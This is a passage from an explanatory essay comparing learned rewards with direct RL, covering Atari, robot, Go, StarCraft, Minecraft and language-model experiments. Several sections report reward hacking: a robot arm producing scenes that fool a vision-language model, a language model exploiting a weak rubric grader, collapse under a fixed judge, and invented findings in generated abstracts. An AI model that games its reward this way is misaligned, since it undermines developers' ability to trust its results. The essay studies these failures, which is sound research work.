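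The researchers compared T-REX with direct RL on the true reward by measuring how far each simulated robot travelled. The running robot's distance was 90 in the best recording, 143 with T-REX and 199 with direct RL. For the hopping robot, the distances were 8.0, 15.8 and 15.9, so T-REX matched direct RL. The four-legged robot reached only 7 with T-REX, although the recordings included a run of 55. In all three tasks, the T-REX agent also received the designers' penalty for using too much force.

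For these robots, Brown and colleagues also ranked the recordings without using the score, ordering them by when the training agent had produced them and assuming that later ones were better. With this ranking, the running robot reached 155. The assumption would suit a person who is still learning a skill, but not an expert who is no longer improving.

### Making rankings out of noise

The same group then looked for a way to get rankings without asking anyone. Brown, Goo and Niekum call their method D-REX, and it works as follows:

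1. Train a network to imitate the unranked recordings.
2. Let the imitator play, but replace a fraction ε of its actions with random ones. For Atari, the researchers used values of ε between 0.02 and 1, with 20 games at each of five levels.
3. Rank the games by their noise, with the least noisy on top.
4. Run T-REX on these rankings, then train an agent on the resulting reward.

The 100 games give 4,000 ranked pairs without anyone having to look at them. The method assumes that the demonstrator plays better than chance and that more noise makes play worse. If a player trained to imitate the Freeway demonstrator makes fewer crossings as its button presses become more random, D-REX can learn to reward crossings.

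Brown and colleagues proved a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator. The demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible total must be greater than

d + 2e / (1 − γ)

where e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and d measures how far the trained agent's behaviour is from the best possible. With γ = 0.99, the second term is 200e. If a player falls 10 points short, the learned reward has to be correct to within 0.05 in every state, even if d is zero. An agent may still improve when the condition fails, but the formula shows why weak demonstrators are easier to beat.

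D-REX beat the best recording in eight of nine tasks. On Beam Rider it scored 7,220, against 2,216 for the best recording, and on a running robot 973 against 188. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 against 14. Its 22,544 points at Q*bert came from a known loophole that allows almost unlimited scoring. To check that D-REX had learned more than the value of staying alive, the researchers trained other agents on a reward of 1 per step. D-REX outscored them in every Atari game except Pong.

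The demonstrators were again partly trained RL agents, and the results don't include an agent fully trained on the true score. D-REX therefore shows that a learner can surpass a mediocre player without extra labels, but not that it can match direct RL.

D-REX also has trouble with the mistakes that Christiano worried about most. It treats whatever becomes rarer with noise as probably good. If a Freeway player always presses a little late, the imitator will too, and noise will make the habit less regular. The ranking then won't show that late presses are a mistake, and might even lead D-REX to reward them. A person ranking real games by their results would not have this problem.

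### Rewards for robots

Robots have no built-in score. To train a robot directly on a reward, an engineer has to write a test of success, for example by tracking coloured pixels in part of a camera image. Recent work replaces this test with a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text from the internet. The model classifies each attempt as a success or failure, based on a video of the attempt and a description of the task.

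The model's mistakes can ruin training. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to put a nut on a peg, with such a model's output as the reward. The reward rose, but the arm never completed the task because it had learned to produce scenes that the model wrongly accepted.

Demo2Reward uses a few recordings to improve the task description. A person marks the moments in each recording when the task is complete. A second model then rewrites the description up to 100 times, keeping a new version only if it makes the first model's outputs agree better with the person's marks. This comparison penalises false alarms much more than missed successes. For a task in which the arm moves a can, the false-alarm rate on the recordings fell from 26% to zero, but the share of real successes the first model detected also fell, from 100% to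 69%.

Gumbsch and colleagues tested this by training a real robot arm to put a lid on a pot. They collected 20 demonstrations by remote control and compared three rewards: the model's output with the original description, its output with the improved description, and a hand-written test. All the agents used the same RL algorithm, which also learns from the demonstrations. Averaged over three training runs, the improved description led to about the same success rate as the hand-written test. After around 100 attempts, it was 20% ahead of the original description.

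Demo2Reward matched direct RL on a physical robot, but only on one short task with few runs. The hand-written test was crude, since it only checked whether the gripper had come within a few centimetres of a target position. In simulation, where the true success signal was exact, Demo2Reward usually did worse than the true reward, though it came close on a task of pushing a mug under a coffee machine. The method gives only a yes or no, and the researchers warn that it could fail if the view changes after people record the demonstrations. They did not test whether the robot outperformed the people who controlled it.

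Demo2Reward uses much more information than Cannell's learner would have had. Besides recordings, it uses a written goal, a person's labels and what a vision-language model learned from the internet. Cannell expected a learner to need detailed assumptions about human brains, but Demo2Reward instead relies on general knowledge about images and language, without modelling the demonstrator's mind or mistakes.

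*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward from successful behaviour alone, without examples of failure or labels showing how far a task has progressed. It trains a network to predict how a scene should change over the next half second, using videos of people and robots completing tasks. The robot's reward depends on how closely the real change matches the predicted one in direction and size. A change in the right direction but half the predicted size earns 0.35 out of 1, and a change in the opposite direction earns a negative reward.

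Zhang and colleagues used this reward to train simulated robots from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave door, with five training runs for each task. The robots succeeded almost every time on both tasks. Under the same conditions, robots trained on Robo-Dopamine, a rival learned reward that estimates how much of a task is complete, solved neither. On the microwave task, the 20% of training checkpoints with the highest predicted reward had a true success rate of 0.5% with Robo-Dopamine and 100% with Dream2Reward.

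That experiment compares learned rewards with each other, not with the true success signal. Direct RL could hardly have reached a much higher success rate on these two tasks, but it might have needed less practice.

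## How do learned rewards compare with automatic checking in language models?

Language models allow a better comparison of learned and written rewards than robots or Atari games do. Developers train language models on both, often with the same algorithm, and a program can check many of the models' answers exactly.

A language model writes text one token, or word fragment, at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. Developers first train it to predict a huge amount of human text and often fine-tune it to imitate good answers. To improve it further with RL, they need a reward for its answers.

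### Three sources of reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier checks each answer. It might compare the solution of a maths problem with the known result, or run a piece of code against a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and gives each answer the score

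(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If all eight are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

RLVR trains a language model directly on rewards from an automatic check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises developers to make tasks verifiable whenever they can, because a program gives the same verdict every time and costs almost nothing to run, and because a model finds loopholes more easily in a learned reward than in a program. But RLVR needs a reliable verifier, and no program can check whether a piece of advice is helpful. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this requirement confines RLVR to areas such as maths and programming.

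For those tasks, RLHF uses a reward model that developers fit to people's comparisons of answers. Adversarial IRL needs only a collection of expert answers, without a verifier or comparisons. The language model earns reward when the judging network, called the critic, classifies the model's answer as the expert's. Of the three methods, this is the closest to Cannell's proposal, because the reward comes from examples of what people (or other experts) do.

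### Training too hard on a learned reward

A reward model makes mistakes, and RL finds the answers that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human comparisons was too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models, or proxies. They then trained a language model on each proxy and tracked how the larger reward model scored its answers, treating that score as the true reward.

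The true score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before RL. The true gain was close to

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at d = 2.7 and is gone by d = 7.4. The proxy's own score gives little warning, because it can keep rising after the true score has started to fall.

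Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better true scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A standard precaution is to penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. In this experiment, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits their results too.

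More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developers allow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the possible gain by only about 41%. The reason is that M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of a large number of random draws improves very slowly as the number grows. If the developers let K grow faster than log M, they risk over-optimisation.

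An accurate verifier has no such limit because its results stay correct however much the model's answers change during training. It can still fail to check for something its designers wanted. The law also assumes that developers collect all the comparisons in advance, whereas in the Atari experiments, continued judging during training corrected the learned rewards.

### Writing the criteria down

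Rubrics are a popular way to compute rewards for tasks without a verifier. A rubric lists weighted criteria for one question, and a language model judges which of them an answer meets. The reward is the weight of the good criteria met plus the weight of the bad ones avoided, divided by the total weight, with minus signs ignored. Suppose a medical question has a criterion worth 5 for advising an urgent appointment, one worth 3 for naming a drug interaction, and one worth −2 for suggesting a dose without asking the patient's age. An answer that advises the appointment, misses the interaction and suggests no dose scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

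A rubric makes the goal easier to inspect than a single score does, but the model can still exploit the grader. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong grader. Three leading models checked the grader's decisions. Under the weak grader, the reward rose sharply while the checkers' scores levelled off. Early in training on the medical questions, all three checkers rejected 39% of the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit, and by the end they rejected 65%. Under the strong grader, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Many of the weak grader's errors were simple, such as giving full credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion.

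Even the strong grader could not make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original one. The trained model covered more of the required points, but its answers became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A rubric is partly a written reward, so this failure resembles what happens when an agent is trained directly on a reward and the designer forgot to include something. Rubrics may work best alongside verifiers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a project that got better results by using verifiers for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones than by using either alone.

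Another remedy is to keep retraining the judge on the model's latest answers, as adversarial IRL does. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write research abstracts, using real biomedical abstracts as examples. With a fixed judge, the reward kept rising, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a judge trained alongside the model, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical and their topics stayed varied. The two judges were also different models with different ways of scoring, so retraining may not explain the whole difference.

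### RARO

Researchers can compare adversarial IRL for text with RLVR most directly on tasks that have a verifier, because they can give the verifier to the RLVR model and hide it from the IRL model. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) made this comparison in *Escaping the Verifier* with a method called RARO, which they presented at ICML in 2026.

The critic in RARO sees a question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the model. It reasons in writing and then picks the expert's answer or declares a tie. In the maths tasks, the rewards were:

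| Critic's decision | Critic's reward | Model's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the model's answer | 0 | 1 |

The critic therefore does best to declare a tie whenever its chance of picking correctly is below 55%. Without this option, a critic facing two equally good answers would have to guess, and the model's reward would be mostly noise. The same language model writes answers and acts as the critic. Half of the critic's cases come from a store of the model's earlier answers. When Cai and colleagues removed the store, the model cycled through tricks that had fooled the critic before, and training eventually collapsed.

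The first task was a version of Countdown, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. For example, it can combine 19, 11, 48 and 6 as 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). The second task used DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 varied maths problems. The models came from the Qwen2.5 family, and none had previously learned to reason at length. Every method had a limit of 2,048 tokens for reasoning.

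| Task and model size | Before training | Imitation | RARO | RLVR | Share of RLVR's gain that RARO achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% | 94% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% | 55% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% | 59% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% | 60% |

RARO beat imitation and lost to RLVR in every row. It nearly matched RLVR on Countdown but achieved only a little over half of RLVR's gain on DeepMath, probably because Countdown answers are easier to check. Checking one takes three steps of arithmetic, even if finding it took twenty attempts. In DeepMath, when the two answers disagree, the critic may have to solve the problem to tell which is the expert's. Two tasks are not enough to establish this explanation, but it fits how the method works. RARO's share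 of RLVR's gain hardly grew with model size, since larger models are better at solving problems as well as at judging them.

A trained critic can also choose among several attempts at the same problem. With this selection, RARO scored 75.0% on Countdown, compared with 71.0% for RLVR with several attempts. On DeepMath, the largest RARO model's score rose to 68.4%, still below RLVR's 76.9%.

Imitation was at a disadvantage in this experiment because the expert data contained answers without any reasoning. The model trained by imitation learned to answer straight away, while RARO and RLVR both gave the model practice at reasoning first. This helps explain why imitation left two of the DeepMath models slightly worse than before.

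Cai and colleagues also applied RARO to poetry, where no verifier exists. They used about 40,000 published poems as the expert answers and GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 chose the RARO model's poem over the published one in 7.8% of cases at 1.5 billion parameters, 17.2% at 3 billion and 25.0% at 7 billion. The largest model trained by imitation won 5.9% of its comparisons. GPT-5's judgments may differ from those of human readers, but it supplied no reward during training, so the RARO model could not learn to exploit it.

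### R-AIRL

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used expert demonstrations that include the reasoning. The critic in their method, R-AIRL, scores the steps of a written solution. It has three versions, which give scores at the last token, at every 15th token, or at every token.

They tested it on school maths problems (GSM8K), ten-option questions from many academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medical exam questions (MedReason). The table gives the best of the three versions in each case. The last column is for the model trained on an outcome reward, which depends on whether the final answer is correct.

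| Task | Model | Imitation | R-AIRL, best version | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 50.6% | 53.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4% | 67.6% | 69.2% |
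| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4% | 69.3% | 71.8% |

The outcome reward won every time, by 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points. R-AIRL clearly beat imitation in school maths, but elsewhere its lead was at most 2.5 points, and it did worse than imitation twice, both times with Llama3.1-8B. Imitation did relatively better here than in Cai and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the models had full reasoning to copy. On two sets of olympiad-style problems, Qwen3-4B scored below 5% with every method, which is too low to compare the methods.

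Choosing the best version somewhat overstates R-AIRL's performance, although the version that judges only the last token beat imitation in the same seven cases. The more detailed versions were less stable. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, judging every token lowered the score to 38.4%, far below imitation.

The way the critic learns makes these narrow gaps less surprising. A critic trained only to tell the expert's solutions from the model's could do so by style, so Fanconi and colleagues gave it good and bad examples from both. The good examples are the expert's solutions and any of the model's solutions that reach the expert's final answer. The bad examples are the model's other solutions and expert solutions with deliberately added errors.

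R-AIRL compares each of the model's final answers with the expert's. If the expert is right, this gives the same verdict as a verifier that knows the correct answer. Fanconi and colleagues describe the comparison as weak supervision that needs no verifier. It does avoid writing one, but it carries most of the information in an outcome reward, and the method depends on it. In a test on GSM8K, a smaller model scored 31% without the comparison and 56% with it. The results therefore measure how much is lost when a critic passes on a known answer, more than whether a critic can work out a goal from behaviour.

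R-AIRL can help locate an error within a solution, which a final-answer check cannot do. Fanconi and colleagues inserted single errors into correct solutions and looked for the point where the learned reward dropped most sharply. In the best case, this point was within seven tokens of the error 86% of the time.

### What if the experts made mistakes?

Both methods treat the expert's answers as correct and do not model human error. In these experiments, the answers were almost always correct. Cai and colleagues, for example, took their Countdown solutions from GPT-5 and discarded the puzzles it could not solve.

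With fallible experts, adversarial training runs into the problem that Christiano described. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, give the score that an ideal critic assigns to an answer when it judges one answer at a time:

D = ρ / (ρ + π)

where ρ is how often the expert gives that answer and π how often the model does. Suppose the experts get a certain question right 70% of the time and make the same mistake the other 30%, while the model is always right. The correct answer then scores 0.7/(0.7 + 1), or 0.41, and the mistake scores 0.3/(0.3 + 0), or 1. The critic pays the model more for the mistake, because only experts make it. The two scores become equal when the model makes the mistake 30% of the time, exactly as often as the experts do.

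A real critic might not learn the experts' mistakes as precisely as an ideal one would. But nothing in the method favors the correct answer over the mistake, so its success here does not show that it could surpass human experts in the way Cannell wanted. If the solutions it learns from are good, it can be better than the experts at finding answers, as RARO is when it solves new puzzles after seeing only finished solutions.

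### Larger critics

Cai and colleagues used one model for both roles, so the critic's ability is tied to the model's. Bou and colleagues used separate models and made the critic larger. Their method, RAL, otherwise works much like the formula above. The critic sees one answer at a time and estimates the probability that it came from the expert. This probability is the model's reward.

They compared it with RLVR on three tasks. A model with 0.6 billion parameters had to multiply two four-digit numbers. A model with 1.7 billion had to play a version of Countdown by writing its solution into a program, and one with 8 billion had to work out a molecule's chemical formula from a standard text description of its structure.

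| Task | Imitation | RLVR | RAL, critic the same size as the model | RAL, largest critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% (4 billion) |
| Countdown | 44.9% | 85.8% | 71.8% | 87.8% (32 billion) |
| Chemical formulas | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% (32 billion) |

With the largest critics, the learned reward matched RLVR within the margin of error on the first two tasks and clearly beat it on the third. This is the strongest result so far for learned rewards in language models. Critic size and training length both affected the results. RAL trained for longer than the RLVR models because it also had to learn its reward.

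The chemistry result probably reflects a weakness of the particular written reward. When all of the model's attempts at a question are wrong, a reward of 0 or 1 gives it nothing to learn from, whereas a critic can score a nearly correct answer above one that is far off. A verifier could do the same by counting how many atoms an answer gets wrong. Bou and colleagues computed that number but used it only to evaluate the results. Imitation beat both kinds of RL on this task by a wide margin.

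The critics also had information beyond the reference answers. In the multiplication task, their instructions described the expert's answers as exact products. In Countdown, the instructions defined a valid solution and reported whether the model had altered the test file. The expert solutions for Countdown came from GPT-5.5, and the researchers used a program to remove any that were wrong. A large critic with these instructions could presumably do much of the checking with skills it already had. This is easier than inferring an unknown goal, but it is still useful because people can often describe a good answer without being able to write a program that recognises one.

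Damani and colleagues got a less favourable result on a more realistic task, fixing bugs in short Python programs. They used 22,000 bugs with human-written fixes, and started both the model and the critic from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Training on the critic's reward alone produced small, human-looking edits but did not raise the share of programs that worked. Judging whether an edit works requires understanding the program, while judging its size does not. A larger critic might have done better, as it did for Bou and colleagues, but nobody has yet reported testing one on these bugs.

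The critic was more useful when combined with a verifier. Damani and colleagues multiplied the two rewards, so a fix received no reward unless it passed the tests, and received more if it also looked human. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with RLVR. The RLVR model tended to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to, while the model trained on both rewards made edits about as small as a person's. The verifier also removes the incentive to copy any expert mistakes that the tests catch.

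Where no verifier exists, the alternatives to a learned reward are imitation and general-purpose models. In their largest experiment, Bou and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters to write grant abstracts for the US National Institutes of Health from a title alone, using a critic with 235 billion parameters. People who had or were studying for biomedical doctorates saw a real abstract beside a generated one and tried to tell which was generated. They chose wrongly 55% of the time for the trained model, 44% for the same model before this training, and between 21% and 37% for three leading commercial models. Five language models acting as judges chose wrongly 35% of the time for the trained model and 4% or less for every other method.

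The trained model's abstracts had more coherent arguments, with hypotheses that followed from preliminary findings. Because the model had only a title to work from, it made up those findings. The critic had no information about actual laboratory findings, so an invented result could earn as much reward as a real one.

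## Does starting from human data help or limit an agent trained on a reward?

A verifier checks whether a language model's answer is right but doesn't help the model find one. A win or loss at the end of a board game is a similar signal. An agent that trains on such a reward from scratch has to succeed by chance before it can learn from a success. An agent can instead imitate people first and then train on the reward. In that case, the human data only supply a starting policy, and nobody infers a reward from them. Starting from that policy may greatly reduce how much the agent has to search, but it may also keep the agent close to human habits.

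### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's early AlphaGo programs, which played the board game Go, started from human games. A policy network learned to predict experts' moves, and RL then improved it. A value network learned to predict the winner from any position. During play, a search looked ahead, using the policy network to select promising moves and the value network to evaluate the resulting positions. In March 2016, one of these programs beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

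AlphaGo Zero learned without a single human game. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain, it uses one network, which starts with random weights and improves through self-play:

1. Given a position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result, between −1 and 1.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulated lines of play, favouring moves that have a high p or have done well so far. The number of times it tries each move gives a better set of probabilities, π.
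3. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules then give a result z of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights.

The network thus learns to guess immediately the moves that the search took 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better guesses and finds even stronger moves.

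A version that trained for three days played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours, it overtook the program that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months, and it later beat that program 100–0 in a match. A larger version trained for 40 days and played 29 million games. The table gives ratings on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Human games in training | Chips used in play | Elo |
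|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

The 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero is a poor measure of how much human data limited AlphaGo Lee, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same games, a newer type of layer added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

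AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison. It had the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11, about what its lead of 327 Elo points predicts. The human games may not explain all of that lead, because Master also used input features that its designers had written by hand.

Master had already beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games had not held it anywhere near human level. If those games did limit Master, the limit could be detected only by comparing it with another program.

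Imitation alone did much worse. Silver and colleagues trained the same kind of network to predict moves in amateur games from an online Go server. On a separate set of professional games, it predicted 54.3% of moves, while the network trained by self-play for three days predicted 49.0%. The imitation network also played better at first, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours. As with the models of human choices discussed earlier, the model that predicted people more accurately was less useful for achieving their goals.

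Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero discovered many standard human sequences for the corners of the board, and later dropped some of them for variations that professionals had not known. It was slow to learn "ladders", a capturing pattern that human beginners learn early. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attributed its strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

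Go suits this approach unusually well. The program knew the rules, so it could simulate any line of play with very little computation. Every game has a winner, even when both sides play at random, so the network had results to learn from at the start. In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, which keeps games from being hopeless or trivial. An untrained agent that never completes a crossing in Freeway has none of these advantages.

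### AlphaStar and the replays

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. It also has a clear winner, but an agent has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and makes thousands of choices in a ten-minute game. The agent sees only the enemy units that its own units can see.

DeepMind's AlphaStar relied on recordings of human games. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain why with the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground troops. Aircraft might be better, but an agent that builds a few and uses them badly will lose more often, so reinforcement learning steers it back to ground troops. To discover that aircraft are worth having, it would need to happen upon a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps.

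AlphaStar used the replays in three ways. It learned to imitate them before RL began. During RL, it received a penalty whenever its choices moved away from those of the imitating network. In some games, it was also given a strategy from a replay, such as an order for constructing buildings, and received extra reward for following it. Vinyals and colleagues added these one at a time in a simplified setting, with one map and one pair of armies.

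| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| RL starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

RL without human data did not reach the level of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent, which rated 418 on this scale. A longer run might have done better, as each run was limited to ten billion steps.

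Training on the reward after starting from imitation scored only 84 points higher than imitation alone. Adding the penalty raised the score by another 380. Without the penalty, the agent probably soon forgot most of the human strategies and settled on the few that were winning at the time. Human data helped here more as a continuing source of strategies to try than as a head start.

The full system trained for 44 days against a growing league of its own past versions and agents built to exploit its weaknesses. When Vinyals and colleagues entered it anonymously on the game's official server, it ranked above 99.8% of human players, compared with 84% for the imitating network. RL on the true reward therefore took the agent well past the average of the people it had copied, after human data had got it to a point where that reward was informative.

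AlphaStar's designers also used the replays to change the reward. The agent earned points for building things in the same order as a human player, so it was no longer training purely on wins. But the designers wrote this bonus by hand and did not try to infer the players' goal, which was already known. The version that played on the server was free to choose its own strategy.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

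Minecraft is a game with no winner, in which players dig up blocks and use them to make tools for reaching better materials. Players work through wood, stone and iron before they can make a diamond tool, which can take a skilled person over 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used online videos of people playing Minecraft. The videos don't show which keys the player pressed, so an agent can't imitate them directly. The researchers therefore recorded a small amount of play along with the keys and mouse movements, and trained a model to infer the action from the change on the screen. They used this model to label the huge collection of online videos, then trained a second network to imitate the labelled play. After further training with RL, that network could craft diamond tools, which no computer agent had been reported to do before.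 The researchers called their hardest tasks "impossible to learn from scratch via reinforcement learning".

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, soon suggested that the earlier claim was too strong, because it collected diamonds in Minecraft without any human recordings. It learns a world model from its own play, then trains its policy on imagined games inside that model, so it gets far more practice from each real step. Its task was somewhat easier, though, because it had to find a diamond but not make a tool from it, it used a simplified set of actions instead of a mouse and keyboard, and blocks broke faster than usual. It also received a reward for each of the 12 items on the way to a diamond. Someone who knew how people play Minecraft had to write that list, so the agent received some human knowledge through its reward.

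Dreamer 4 (Hafner and colleagues, 2025) learned a world model from recordings of people playing Minecraft and practised inside that model. It then found diamonds using mouse and keyboard actions, without having played the real game during training, and did better than imitation of the same recordings. The recordings showed it how the world reacts as well as how people act, and the world's reactions are useful to learn from even if the players are mediocre. Where practice in the real environment is slow or dangerous, learning a world model may be the more valuable use of human data.

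### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

For language models, the most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Both started from the same network, which DeepSeek had pretrained to predict text. DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero directly with RL, without any worked examples of how to reason. For R1, it first fine-tuned the network on a few thousand examples of long, readable reasoning.

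R1-Zero's reward came from simple rules that checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek wrote that it avoided a learned reward because the model might exploit one during large-scale RL, and because retraining the reward model to prevent this would take extra computing and complicate the whole process. Gao and colleagues' experiments with over-optimised reward models suggest that the worry about exploitation was reasonable.

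R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, although no one had shown it how. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages.

R1 scored 79.8% on the same test, and its output was much easier to read. On graduate-level science questions, it scored slightly lower than R1-Zero, at 71.5% against 73.3%. The better results can't be attributed entirely to the examples of reasoning, because R1 also went through a second round of both fine-tuning and RL. In that last round of RL, DeepSeek did use learned reward models to judge whether general answers were helpful and harmless, because no rule could check this.

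DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, and found that this slightly lowered its performance. This is a small, direct measurement of how much worse an agent performs when it has to reason in a way that people can follow.

R1-Zero learned more from human data than AlphaGo Zero, the system its name recalls. Its fine-tuning used no human examples of reasoning, but its pretraining had already covered an enormous amount of human writing, including many solved maths problems.

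R1-Zero could hardly have learned without pretraining on human text. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO, which needs at least one correct answer in a group to learn from. If a model gets a question right 1% of the time, a group of eight answers contains a correct one about 8% of the time, which is enough to begin learning. A network with random weights produces meaningless tokens and is very unlikely to write a correct solution. Pretraining made R1-Zero good enough to earn some reward from the start, as human replays did for AlphaStar.

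### Does RL add anything that pretraining did not supply?

If RL can only reinforce answers that the model already gives now and then, perhaps it adds no new abilities. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave each model k attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. A model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt solves the problem with probability

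1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After RL, it always solves one of them and never solves the other. With a single attempt, the average success rate rises from 5% to 50%. With 64 attempts, the original model has a 96% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the trained model's average is still 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the hundreds. They concluded that current RL methods make a model better at producing solutions it could already reach, but narrow the range of problems it can solve. Training on a stronger model's reasoning did extend that range.

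Other researchers soon disputed the conclusion. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, especially given hundreds of attempts. When they counted an attempt as correct only if the reasoning was also sound, the RL-trained model kept its lead. Nvidia researchers argued in a 2025 paper on a method called ProRL that earlier training runs had been too short. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, and it learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the original model had failed on every attempt.

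No finite number of failures proves that a model could never have succeeded, so this dispute is partly about what to call an ability. In practice the distinction matters less than it seems, because making familiar steps more reliable can let a model do tasks it would almost never have completed before. If a pretrained model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time, it will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If RL does nothing more than raise the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will complete the task about 36% of the time.

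Yue and colleagues' finding is still evidence about the limits of the usual training method. AlphaGo Zero played an opponent as strong as itself, so its problems got harder as it improved. A language model trained on a fixed set of maths questions has little left to learn from once it can solve most of them.

### Silver and Sutton's case against human data

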